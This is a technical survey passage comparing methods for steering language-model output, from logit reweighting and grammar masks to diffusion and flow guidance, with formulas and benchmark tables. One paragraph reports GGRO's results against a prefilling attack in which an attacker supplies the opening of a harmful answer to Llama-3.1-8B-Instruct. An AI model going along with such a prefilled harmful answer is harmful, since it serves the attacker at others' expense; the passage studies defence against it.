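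Here c is the requested attribute, c̄ is its opposite, and P(c) and P(c̄) are their prior probabilities. A language model scores its entire vocabulary in a single pass, so two passes, one in each mode, are enough to classify every possible next token. GeDi then multiplies the large model's probabilities by the classifier's, raised to a power ω above 1:

p(v | prefix, c) ∝ p(v | prefix) × p(c | prefix + v)^ω

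The comparison also cancels out whatever the two modes share. A small model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely in both modes, so the word gets little or no boost when GeDi steers text about something else. Besides using ω, Krause and colleagues depart from Bayes' rule by adjusting the probabilities for text length and deleting some candidates with low classifier scores. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the model alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

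DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also uses two small models but leaves out the classifier. It subtracts the logits of the model trained on undesirable text (the "anti-expert") from those of the other (the "expert") and adds the difference to the main model's:

adjusted logit = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. If the expert gives "superb" twice the probability that the anti-expert does, α = 2 multiplies its weight by four. Before applying the correction, DExperts sets the logits of the main model's least likely tokens to −∞, so the experts cannot raise the probability of a word that makes no sense in context.

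Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on prompts that GPT-2 Large continues positively about half the time. DExperts raised the share of positive continuations from 50.0% to 94.5%, while PPLM raised it only to 52.7%. DExperts also did less damage as measured by perplexity, which rose from 29.3 to 45.8 with DExperts and to 142.1 with PPLM. DExperts was less effective on prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, producing a positive continuation only 36.4% of the time.

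### What logit edits need from the model

Users can edit logits with access only to the token probabilities. They need no gradients, stored activations or specially trained diffusion model, and they can inspect each edit as a number. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-3 Ada, which they could use only through OpenAI's programming interface, where they saw only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Even so, DExperts cut toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293, about the level it reached with GPT-2. These scores are the worst among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. PPLM could not have run on Ada because the interface supplied no gradients.

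Some companies have not let users see the full distribution over tokens, which is why *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* excludes OpenAI's hosted models. The argument from access is therefore strongest for models with public weights, where the user can also replace the language model and keep the classifier. FUDGE's classifier, for example, works with any language model that uses the same tokenization.

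A stronger model may gain less from a constraint. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints that matched the task helped Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. A large model already writes mostly valid code, so a constraint has fewer errors to prevent.

### Length without a classifier

FUDGE's 46.9% on Li and colleagues' length task is not the ceiling for logit-level control, because a logit-level method doesn't need a learned classifier to control length. For a review of 14 tokens, a program can count the tokens and apply two rules:

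- During the first 14 draws, set the logit of the end-of-text token to −∞.
- At the 15th draw, set every other logit to −∞.

The rules then guarantee that every review has exactly 14 tokens. If the model's tokens are pieces of words and the user wants 14 words, the same method works, but the program has to count the tokens that begin a word.

Yang and Klein call such constraints "prefix-checkable", meaning that a system can guarantee them by never choosing a word that immediately breaks the rule. They note that Hafez, an earlier poetry generator, enforced metre and rhyme this way and could have scored perfectly on their couplet test. They left such rules out of FUDGE because attributes like topic and formality can't be checked this way. The 46.9% therefore measures how well a general-purpose classifier does a task that a counter can do perfectly. Diffusion-LM did not use a classifier for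 length either, so the counter is the fairer comparison.

The mask does not ensure that the sentence ends well. Diffusion-LM's 14-token review of Browns Cambridge ended with "located near The Sorrento in the city centre." If an autoregressive model had begun with "Browns Cambridge offers cheap and cheerful Japanese food", the same ending would be cut off at "near The Sorrento in the". Requiring a full stop as the last token would only change the ending to "near The Sorrento in." To end the sentence naturally, the model has to predict how the sentence will continue and, well before the last token, favour words that leave room for an ending.

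### How masks distort the distribution

Forecasting from an unfinished text is the weak point of all these methods, and a mask does no forecasting. It allows every token that could lead to a valid text, however unlikely the model is to produce that text. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a grammar for strings of five digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. If all strings are equally likely under the model, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so the model picks 0 half the time. The only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so its probability becomes 50%.

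A grammar mask can defeat the user's request. Park and colleagues asked the open model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time without the mask. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. All the masked strings satisfied the grammar, but the model often chose 0 first, after which the mask allowed only 00000.

The problem is worst when the permitted tokens have little probability before masking. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that is about to start a chatty answer with "Ok" when the mask forces it into a data format. The paper suggests letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, then generating the constrained version with the draft in context.

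The exact correction is again Bayes' rule applied to one token at a time, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes as

p(v | prefix, valid) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

Here h is the probability that the model, without steering, would complete the prefix into a valid text. In the example, h is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1, so the correct odds are 1 to 16. A grammar mask replaces every value of h above zero with 1. FUDGE instead trains a classifier to estimate h.

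The formula is the best theoretical argument for steering at the logits, because it holds for any property of a finished text, including its complete syntax tree. But h is hard to calculate exactly, because that requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. FUDGE's poor result on Li and colleagues' syntax trees suggests that its classifier estimated h badly. A better estimator could raise that score without changing the language model, but how much it could improve results on syntax trees is an open question.

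### Better forecasts

Park and colleagues estimate h by trial and error. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary grammar mask, treating every permitted prefix as certain to succeed. After each sample, it calculates how much probability the model placed on forbidden tokens and lowers its estimates to match. In the Mixtral example, the mask weights an opening 0 at 0.45, the probability the model gives it. After sampling 00000, ASAp calculates that valid strings beginning with 0 have a total probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, mainly because the model would almost never stop after five zeros, so it will hardly ever choose 0 first again.

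ASAp converges to the correct distribution with enough samples, but it may need many. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can avoid an error only after encountering it. When errors are common, ASAp becomes nearly as slow as generating texts at random and discarding the bad ones.

Özgü and colleagues move this work to a training stage. Their system, SHIM, generates 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar and records which are valid. It then trains a small model to predict validity from the parser's current state, the partly written symbol and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logits of the tokens that the mask allows. The method resembles FUDGE, except that the parser has already extracted the relevant information from the prefix.

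Tests on grammars for logical formulas and database queries measured each method's KL divergence from the correct distribution, which is how much the two distributions differ. SHIM's was four to five times lower than the plain mask's and about ten times lower than ASAp's. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as the mask, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. SHIM depends on the model producing enough valid texts by chance to learn from, and a request for one particular syntax tree would probably yield very few.

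### Sequential Monte Carlo

Another approach is to write several texts at once and drop the ones that are going badly. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, start with a set of empty texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1. They then repeat three steps:

1. Each particle gains one token, which the model draws under the grammar mask.
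2. The system multiplies the particle's weight by L, the total probability that the model had given to the permitted tokens. If L is small, the mask has forced the model to write something it considered unlikely.
3. The system draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so it copies promising texts and drops poor ones. It skips this step while the weights are still fairly even.

The five-digit example shows why the weights correct the distortion. After a first digit of 1, the mask removes nothing, so L and the weight both stay at 1. After a 0, the mask removes half the probability at each of the four remaining positions, so the weight falls to 1/16. The masked model generates 00000 with probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings with probability 1/32. Multiplying these probabilities by the weights gives 1/32 for all 17 strings, which rescales to the correct 1/17. With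 a limited number of particles, the result is approximate.

The second step can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. The method only has to run a simulator or test program on each particle, and it can do so after the particle has completed a line of code. These checks give the method more information than any grammar can.

Loula and colleagues tried it on four tasks with ten particles. In goal inference, the model had to write a formal description of a planning goal, and a simulator checked the description against a plan for reaching it. For Python, the system ran the unfinished program on a test case and looked for errors. For SQL, it checked that column names belonged to the right tables, and for molecules, a validator checked the unfinished molecule. The scores below are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure how closely the molecules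 resemble drugs. The base models were versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for Python.

| Task | Model alone | Grammar mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Molecule design | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Python for data science | 0.213 | – | 0.407 |
| Text-to-SQL | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

There is no mask result for the Python task because the unconstrained model already wrote grammatical code reliably. The extra checks rarely added more than 30 milliseconds per token.

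Most of the improvement came from the extra checks and from redistributing computation among the particles. Weighting by L alone, which corrects the mask's distortion, raised text-to-SQL from 0.559 to 0.597 but made no significant difference to goal inference. Loula and colleagues suggest that masks may distort these tasks less than they distort ordinary prose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that logit edits combine well with outside checks, but weaker evidence that they can match Diffusion-LM on the syntax of English sentences. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) brings the method closer to that problem by using yes-or-no constraints to control grammar for language learners.

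Sequential Monte Carlo partly compensates for a left-to-right model's inability to revise earlier tokens. It cannot repair a bad opening, but it can abandon one and continue from a better one. This works only if at least one particle has started well and the weights distinguish it early enough. Without resampling, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the masked model's distribution.

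*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo for the same purpose. This method keeps the beginning of a finished text, rewrites the rest and then accepts or rejects the new version. According to *TreeCoder* (2025), Markov chain Monte Carlo, ASAp and sequential Monte Carlo all converge to the correct distribution but use time and memory differently. Özgü and colleagues found that Markov chain Monte Carlo was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM per valid sample.

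## The case for combining the two

Steering at the logits needs a correction b for every candidate token, and a gradient can supply it. If a classifier accepts the model's logits z as input, one backpropagation gives

b = λ ∇ log p(c | z)

The gradient with respect to the logits estimates, for the whole vocabulary at once, how much raising each logit would help satisfy the control c, whereas FUDGE has to try candidates separately. Another way to combine the two methods is to use a guided diffusion model to plan the text and an autoregressive model to choose the words. Both approaches have working implementations, and both have drawbacks.

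### Diffusion over vocabulary scores

Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2022), in *SSD-LM*, built a diffusion model whose state consists of logits. Each position has one number per vocabulary item, +K for the token itself and −K for all others, where K is a constant. With K = 5 and a vocabulary of "cold", "excellent" and "late", the word "excellent" becomes (−5, 5, −5), and the softmax gives it a probability of 99.99%. Training adds Gaussian noise to these vectors, and the network learns to predict the original tokens. Generation with control repeats four steps:

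1. From the noisy logits, the network predicts clean logits for every position.
2. The system adds the classifier's gradient, multiplied by the guidance strength λ.
3. It chooses a token at each position, for example by sampling from the most probable ones, and turns it back into a vector of +K and −K.
4. It adds noise again, at a slightly lower level.

Suppose the network predicts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the three words, and the scaled gradient is −1, 1.5 and −0.5. Adding the two gives logits of 1, 2.5 and −0.5, which raises the probability of "excellent" from 24% to 79%. This is an ordinary logit edit, except that the next step can change the choice of word. Flow models with one-hot vectors have a similar state.

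Unlike Diffusion-LM, which needs classifiers trained on its own noisy word vectors, SSD-LM can use an existing classifier trained on ordinary text, provided it has the same tokenizer. The classifier normally looks up a vector for each token, but here it receives an average of those vectors, weighted by the token probabilities. Users therefore don't have to train a classifier for every task, and they can use a public classifier even if its training data is private.

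Han and colleagues report that SSD-LM, with 0.4 billion parameters, matched or outperformed GPT-2 on standard measures of quality and diversity, and beat competitive methods on controlled generation. But SSD-LM represents each position with about 50,000 numbers, one for each token in its vocabulary, compared with 16 in Diffusion-LM's model of restaurant reviews. It also writes in blocks from left to right, so that texts can vary in length. The gradient can revise every word in the current block but none in earlier blocks, so part of the autoregressive problem returns for any structure that crosses a block boundary.

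### A guided plan for an autoregressive writer

Lovelace and colleagues argue that errors from logit edits can accumulate as the model generates text. Their system, DGLM, therefore applies the control before the autoregressive model generates anything. It uses Sentence-T5, which encodes the meaning of a passage as a vector of 768 numbers.

Given a prompt, a diffusion network produces a vector for a possible continuation in 50 steps, and a classifier can guide those steps. A small transformer then converts the vector into eight "soft tokens", which act like extra words in the prompt, and the autoregressive model writes the continuation. To teach the model to use the soft tokens, Lovelace and colleagues fine-tuned it with vectors made from the real continuations of its training texts. They fine-tune it only once and use the same model for every control.

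The classifier is a logistic regression:

p(c | x) = σ(u · x + a)

Here x is the sentence vector, u and a are learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The gradient of log p(c | x) is (1 − p) u, where p is the classifier's predicted probability that the text will satisfy the control. The gradient therefore always pushes x in the same direction, and pushes less as p rises.

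The classifier needs no training on noisy vectors because the system applies it to the network's current estimate of the clean vector. Early estimates are unreliable, so the system averages over 32 random points around the estimate. This adds little computation because the classifier is a logistic regression, which is quick to evaluate.

In 2024, DGLM compared well with the earlier plug-and-play methods. Lovelace and colleagues used 5,000 neutral prompts for each task, with 25 continuations per prompt. An external verifier judged sentiment, and Perspective, an online toxicity classifier, scored toxicity. For sentiment, the table shows the percentage of successes; for toxicity, it shows the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation. Perplexity is in brackets. The last row uses a guidance strength of 100 for sentiment and 10 for toxicity.

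| Method | Positive | Negative | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 62.1 (53.6) | 37.9 (53.6) | 0.383 (34.4) |
| PPLM | 64.9 (137.1) | 46.0 (199.1) | 0.376 (40.8) |
| GeDi | 94.4 (140.4) | 90.3 (170.7) | 0.243 (170.5) |
| DExperts | 96.9 (160.8) | 91.8 (61.7) | 0.200 (36.0) |
| DGLM, no guidance | 69.4 (35.6) | 30.6 (35.6) | 0.355 (28.8) |
| DGLM, guided | 98.0 (24.3) | 95.2 (32.8) | 0.135 (33.5) |

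DGLM beats DExperts on sentiment by only one to three points, but its perplexity is much lower. Some of that difference comes from the model rather than the guidance, since DGLM had lower perplexity than GPT-2 even without control. Because a few extreme texts can distort an average perplexity, Lovelace and colleagues removed such texts from the other methods' averages. They found none in DGLM's output, so the filtering did not favour their own system. The guidance succeeded more clearly on toxicity, cutting the score from 0.355 to 0.135 while perplexity rose only from 28.8 to 33.5.

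DGLM can combine controls by adding the losses of two classifiers. When asked for a negative text about sport beginning "The person that makes such decisions", it continued "and coaches the team, is really just a bad sports person". Lovelace and colleagues give only examples and leave a proper evaluation to future work.

### What the plan leaves out

Planning makes short texts slow to generate. DGLM takes 7.4 times as long as GPT-2 to write 32 tokens, but only 2.6 times as long for 128 and 1.7 times for 256. These figures fit a fixed planning time, about as long as GPT-2 takes to write 200 tokens. DExperts takes 3.6 times as long as GPT-2 at any length, so DGLM should become faster than DExperts at around 80 tokens. However, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that writes the text on sequences of at most 96 tokens, so the timing for 256 doesn't show that one plan can control a text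 of that length.

The finished text may also depart from the plan. Lovelace and colleagues measured this by encoding the text with Sentence-T5 and comparing the result with the planned vector. On their scale, random pairs of texts score about 0 and identical vectors score 100. The similarity was 58.5 at the normal setting. It was still 36.7 when they replaced the plan with pure noise, presumably because the text continued the same prompt. The plan therefore has a limited influence on the text.

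Part of this looseness is deliberate. The system adds a little noise to the plan so that the writer can correct the diffusion network's mistakes, and users can add more to give the writer greater freedom. But even without added noise, the similarity rose only to 59.1.

A more basic limitation is that Sentence-T5 is designed to capture meaning and ignore small differences in wording. Its embeddings therefore suit control of sentiment and topic, but are poorly suited to specifying a syntax tree. DGLM gives up much of the control over sentence structure that made Diffusion-LM interesting, and it still uses a left-to-right model to write the sentence.

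*Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, a direct successor to *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, combines the planner and the writer in one model built around GPT-2 Large, with 956 million trainable parameters. Its classifier is a small neural network trained on noisy sentence vectors. One experiment took two continuations of "I went to the carnival and" and compared the probability of each word with and without the correct plan. The plan raised the probability most for words such as "ring toss" and "gold fish" in one story and "lost" and "mirrors" in the other. This fits the view that the vector determines what the text is about and the writer determines the phrasing.

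*CRoCoDiL* (Uziel, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a larger model, using a continuous sentence vector to guide LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter discrete diffusion model. LLaDA estimates the probabilities of each missing word separately, so words it fills in at the same time may not fit together. Guiding them with the same vector reduces this problem. One version also updates the vector as words appear, which DGLM cannot do. Uziel and colleagues report better quality and sampling more than ten times as fast, but only for text generated without a prompt or a requested property. Their results suggest that sentence vectors can guide larger models, but they did not test whether a classifier can use the vectors for control.

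### Why reward models misjudge mixtures of words

Recent work often uses a reward model instead of a sentiment classifier. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score responses for qualities such as helpfulness or safety. Its gradient could show which changes would improve a response. But a discrete diffusion model produces probabilities for its missing words, while a reward model takes actual words as input.

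The obvious solution is the one in SSD-LM, which is to average the word vectors:

e_soft = Σₖ qₖ Eₖ

Here qₖ is the probability of token k, and Eₖ is its vector in the reward model. If a review so far reads "The food was" and the next word is equally likely to be "excellent" or "cold", the reward model receives a vector halfway between their two vectors. No word has that vector, and the reward model was not trained on anything like it, so its score and the gradient may be meaningless.

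An earlier method, APS, avoids averaged inputs by sampling a real word, say "cold", and calculating the reward for that. It then applies the gradient to the probabilities as if the reward model had received the average. But the gradient describes how to improve a text with "cold" in it, while the update changes a distribution that also includes "excellent". This mismatch is small when one word is almost certain and grows as the probabilities spread out.

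Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, combine the two inputs in a method called EntRGi:

input = (1 − w) e_soft + w e_hard, with w = H(q) / log V

The vector e_hard belongs to the sampled word, H(q) is the entropy of the probabilities at that position, and V is the size of the vocabulary. When the model is confident, w is near 0 and the reward model receives the average, which is already close to a real word. When the model is uncertain, w approaches 1 and the reward model receives the sampled word. Reversing this rule gave worse results.

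The weight w rises slowly with entropy, however. For the model in the main experiments, log V is about 11. An even split between "excellent" and "cold" has an entropy of 0.69, so w is only about 0.06 and the reward model's input is still 94% average. EntRGi mostly helps at positions where dozens or hundreds of words are plausible, as often happens early in denoising. The argument that it always improves on APS also depends on the assumption that the reward model's errors are small near real words and grow with distance from them.

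At each denoising step, EntRGi makes three gradient updates to the logits of the missing words before the model fills some of them in. Like the gradient shortcut of Schiff and colleagues, it steers at the logits.

Tejaswi and colleagues tested it on Dream, an open discrete diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts from three benchmarks. Each method produced four responses per prompt. The table shows the average reward of the best response, with the score from a separate 72-billion-parameter judge, on a scale of 1 to 5, in brackets.

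| Method | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, best of four | 2.99 (4.15) | 1.65 (3.91) | 5.11 (4.02) |
| Averages only | 3.95 (4.22) | 2.30 (3.97) | 5.45 (4.02) |
| Sampled words only (APS) | 3.62 (4.22) | 1.87 (3.93) | 5.11 (4.00) |
| EntRGi | 3.91 (4.25) | 2.44 (3.98) | 5.70 (4.04) |

EntRGi has the highest judge score on all three benchmarks, but its advantage over using averages alone is 0.01 to 0.03, about the size of the standard errors. In this setting, soft inputs seem to do less harm than the theory suggests. The difference is larger when Dream samples at a low temperature, reaching 0.17 on RM-Bench.

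The comparison with unguided sampling also doesn't account for speed. With three updates per step, EntRGi produced 0.14 samples per second, against 0.31 for choosing the best of four unguided responses. In a smaller test on 32 prompts, EntRGi with one update ran nearly as fast as unguided sampling, and its best response scored somewhat higher, with a reward of 2.64 against 2.49. With a smaller reward model, EntRGi's best response scored lower, at 1.77 against 1.89.

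EntRGi also needs a reward model that shares at least part of the language model's vocabulary. For LLaDA, about half the tokens had no counterpart in the reward models and received no gradient, but guidance still beat unguided sampling.

### Reward gradients in an autoregressive model

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) introduces GGRO, a method that uses a reward gradient to choose a few tokens. An autoregressive model writes normally until the entropy of its next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. GGRO then uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would improve the response most, and inserts it. The model continues to the next uncertain position. GGRO tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

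GGRO avoids soft inputs because its reward model scores only real text. The gradient is still approximate, because it estimates the effect of replacing a whole word from the effect of a tiny change to its vector. Lin and Zhang found that sampling tokens according to the gradient often produced incoherent text, so they always take the top candidate. Inserting that candidate has the same effect as a mask that bans every other token at that position. GGRO needs gradients from the reward model but only token probabilities from the language model.

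GGRO's best result came from a safety test in which an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer. The attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 54.0% of the time without steering, 34.3% with the best of 64 responses and 26.2% with GGRO. The improvement was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, where accuracy was 54.0% with GGRO and 53.2% with the best alternative. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the attack's success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%, about one point better than the next-best method.

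In an ablation, removing the gradient left GGRO as a search over segments and raised the attack success rate from 26.0% to 38.0%. The search accounts for more than half of the improvement over the unsteered model, and the gradient for the rest. SEA, an earlier method that uses reward gradients to update all the logits directly, reduced the attack success rate to 42.2% but also lowered the helpfulness score from 8.03 to 7.34. GGRO raised that score to 8.75, which supports intervening at only a few positions.

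GGRO took 367 minutes on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, while choosing the best of 64 responses took 1,293. On shorter helpfulness prompts, GGRO was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201. Lin and Zhang attribute its speed on long answers to a higher entropy threshold, which means fewer insertions. On the safety test, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced insertions from 9.7% to 6.3% of tokens, but the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, the same as in the ablation without gradients.

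## Which method wins on comparable models

In 2022, Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-LM with FUDGE, training both language models on the same restaurant reviews. But the two systems differed in the kind of model, the order of generation and the kind of control. Diffusion-LM's classifiers also received a noisy version of the whole sentence, while FUDGE's received only its beginning. Any of these differences could explain Diffusion-LM's large lead on syntax, and Diffusion-LM used no gradient in the length task, which it also won.

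Diffusion-LM was probably the weaker language model, so model quality is unlikely to explain its win on syntax. On the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of news text, Schiff and colleagues list a perplexity of at most 118.62 for Diffusion-LM and 22.32 for an autoregressive transformer. The order of generation, the kind of control and the classifier's input could still explain the win.

Other experiments changed fewer things at once:

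| Comparison | Held constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Diffusion-LM against FUDGE | Training data | Model, order, control, classifier input |
| Yang and Klein: PPLM against FUDGE | Model, order | Control, classifier input |
| Schiff and colleagues: NOS against D-CBG | Model, order | Control, classifier input |
| Lee and colleagues: a guided flow against D-CBG | Model size, training data, access to all positions | Continuous or discrete state, control, classifier input |

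Only the last of these tests gradient guidance in a continuous model on ordinary prose.

### D-CBG on the same molecules

At every denoising step, D-CBG reweights the discrete model's probability for each token v at each position i:

q(v at i) ∝ p(v at i | noisy text) × p(c | noisy text with v at i)^γ

Here c is the requested property and γ is the guidance strength. The classifier classifies text that is still partly masked or randomised, so Schiff and colleagues train it on text with the same kind of noise. After the reweighting, the model samples the token at each position independently.

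Independent draws are fast, but they ignore how words combine. Suppose a positive review starts with "The food was", followed by two masked words. "Not bad" would fit, but the classifier scores "not" while the second word is still masked, and "bad" while the first is, so it will probably give both low scores. Independent draws also cause errors without guidance. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model that has learned only "new york" and "san diego" also produces "new diego" and "san york" if it fills in both words in one step. Taking more steps reduces the problem because later words can then depend on earlier ones.

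D-CBG's one-gradient shortcut replaces the separate classifier scores with an estimate:

log p(c | text with v at i) ≈ log p(c | text) + gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(current token)

Here gᵢ(v) is the gradient's entry for token v at position i. The other two terms are the same for every candidate, so rescaling removes them and leaves a correction of γgᵢ(v) to each logit. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one token for another is a large change.

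Schiff and colleagues tested D-CBG on small molecules written as strings of symbols from a vocabulary of 40. They used an autoregressive model, a masked diffusion model called MDLM, and their own UDLM, which learns to replace random tokens and so can revise any token until generation ends. The three models predict the strings about equally well, with perplexities between 2.02 and 2.19. On each model, they compared reweighting (FUDGE or D-CBG) with gradient steps on hidden activations (PPLM or NOS), tuning every method's settings.

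The goals were a high drug-likeness score, which runs from 0 to 1, and a large number of rings. The table shows the average for new molecules, with the numbers of valid and new molecules out of 1,024 attempts in brackets.

| Model | Control | Drug-likeness | Rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | – | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| Autoregressive | Reweighting (FUDGE) | 0.61 (924, 53) | 4.89 (281, 104) |
| | Gradient (PPLM) | 0.45 (1,007, 142) | 1.92 (1,010, 141) |
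| MDLM | Reweighting (D-CBG) | 0.58 (418, 117) | 4.75 (113, 86) |
| | Gradient (NOS) | 0.45 (506, 240) | 3.51 (248, 194) |
| UDLM | Reweighting (D-CBG) | 0.61 (995, 64) | 4.84 (897, 432) |
| | Gradient (NOS) | 0.47 (548, 159) | 3.96 (574, 244) |

Reweighting wins on all three models. The gradient methods usually generated more new molecules, but that counts for little because they barely steered the output. They left drug-likeness no higher than in the training data and added fewer rings than reweighting did.

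The table also shows the effect of changing the model while keeping the control method similar. FUDGE on the autoregressive model and D-CBG on UDLM reached almost the same number of rings, but UDLM produced three times as many valid molecules and four times as many new ones. In this notation, matching digits mark where a ring opens and closes. The digits can be far apart, so a ring, like a syntax tree, constrains distant parts of the string. UDLM's advantage came from having access to the whole string and being able to revise it, without moving through a continuous space. Revision seems to be more important, because MDLM also has access to the whole string but cannot change a token after filling it in, and only 113 of its molecules were valid.

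This makes it more plausible that much of Diffusion-LM's lead on syntax came from the order of generation. The evidence is indirect, since molecules are short and have a tiny vocabulary. NOS also moves activations inside a discrete model that still draws tokens at every step, so it provides no direct evidence about gradients in a model whose state is continuous throughout.

### How a flow looks ahead

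A flow normally generates text by following its velocity in many small steps. A flow map is a network trained to take large jumps instead. Given the state at time s, the flow map X(s→t) returns the state that the small steps would reach at time t, so X(t→1) goes directly from a partly noisy state at time t to finished text. Lee and colleagues train theirs by distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the results of a slower one.

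Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, use such jumps to guide image generation, in a method called flow map reward guidance, or FMRG. Lee and colleagues apply it to text. To move from time t to a slightly later time t′, the system calculates

new state = X(t→t′)(x) + λ ∇ₓ r( X(t→1)(x) )

The first term is an ordinary step. To compute the second, the system uses the flow map to jump from the current state x to the finished text and scores that text with the reward r. It then backpropagates through the reward model and the flow map to find how to change x so that the finished text scores higher.

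Suppose a half-noisy review could still end in "excellent" or "cold". The denoiser returns an average of the two, which a reward model may misjudge. The flow map returns the one ending that the current state leads to, such as "The food was cold". Because this output is close to real words, the reward model needs training only on clean text, while D-CBG's classifier must be trained on text at every noise level.

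Huang and colleagues derive the update from a trade-off between reward and effort:

minimise ∫ ‖u‖² / (2λ) dt − r(final sample)

Here u is the term that guidance adds to the velocity at each moment. The best u depends on where the guided path will end, which is unknown until the path is finished. Huang and colleagues therefore use the endpoint of the unguided path instead. For weak guidance, the resulting error is proportional to λ². At any strength, this u is also the best choice if guidance will be applied for only one instant. But in a simple Gaussian example, repeating this greedy choice makes the variance of the samples shrink exponentially as λ rises, much faster than in the reward-tilted distribution.

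Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) identify a related limit in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*. Sampling from the reward-tilted distribution requires knowing every ending that could follow from a noisy state and how likely each one is, but a deterministic flow map gives only one. Their alternative, which they tested on images, takes fresh random noise as a second input and returns a different plausible ending each time.

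Text poses a particular difficulty for gradient guidance because finished texts are isolated points in the continuous space, one for each possible string of tokens. A perfect flow map would send nearly every small neighbourhood of noisy states to a single string, so a small change to the state would not change the output, and the gradient would be zero. The learned map avoids this because it outputs token probabilities that come close to 0 and 1 without reaching them. Guidance depends on that remaining uncertainty, so a more accurate flow map could give a weaker signal.

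### Results on web text

Lee and colleagues compared FMRG with D-CBG on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Their flow has 179 million parameters and generates 1,024 tokens at a time. The discrete models were MDLM, which uses masks, and Duo, which uses random tokens instead. All three were trained for a million steps with the same settings. Lee and colleagues used these original models to generate text in 1,024 steps and distilled versions to generate it in 2 to 8 steps. The undistilled flow has no flow map of its own, so its look-ahead at 1,024 steps presumably came from the denoiser's average or from the distilled version.

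The team fine-tuned a small GPT-2 classifier as the reward model for each of four attributes. They trained the topic classifier on news articles, the grammaticality classifier on single sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable, the sentiment classifier on film reviews, and the safety classifier on tweets. Safety here means the absence of offensive language. External verifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa then judged the output. The table shows the average probability that the verifier gave to the requested class, with generative perplexity in brackets.

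| Steps | Model | Topic | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | MDLM | 0.703 (115.1) | 0.255 (106.3) | 0.614 (118.6) | 0.835 (123.9) |
| | Duo | 0.840 (87.5) | 0.202 (96.0) | 0.867 (94.9) | 0.871 (95.2) |
| | Flow | 0.921 (69.3) | 0.240 (59.8) | 0.940 (84.0) | 0.930 (73.1) |
| 8 | MDLM | 0.793 (117.2) | 0.109 (117.4) | 0.477 (117.0) | 0.845 (117.5) |
| | Duo | 0.622 (114.0) | 0.099 (116.6) | 0.506 (113.6) | 0.850 (113.2) |
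| | Flow | 0.840 (98.9) | 0.131 (91.0) | 0.948 (102.0) | 0.903 (98.4) |
| 4 | MDLM | 0.469 (330.2) | 0.031 (327.9) | 0.509 (327.8) | 0.848 (327.9) |
| | Duo | 0.491 (243.7) | 0.035 (251.8) | 0.519 (246.8) | 0.846 (246.0) |
| | Flow | 0.723 (115.1) | 0.065 (110.0) | 0.852 (117.8) | 0.883 (115.9) |
| 2 | MDLM | 0.274 (888.8) | 0.025 (893.2) | 0.384 (891.3) | 0.834 (893.5) |
| | Duo | 0.370 (911.5) | 0.026 (924.3) | 0.237 (909.8) | 0.837 (913.9) |
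| | Flow | 0.670 (131.8) | 0.043 (128.5) | 0.775 (134.0) | 0.869 (133.1) |

The flow achieves higher rewards with lower perplexity in 15 of the 16 combinations of attribute and step count. Lee and colleagues conclude that it does so at every number of steps, but on grammaticality at 1,024 steps MDLM scores 0.255 and the flow 0.240. That gap is small, and none of the models did well on grammaticality. The flow beats Duo on both measures in all 16 combinations, which is a strong result for gradient guidance.

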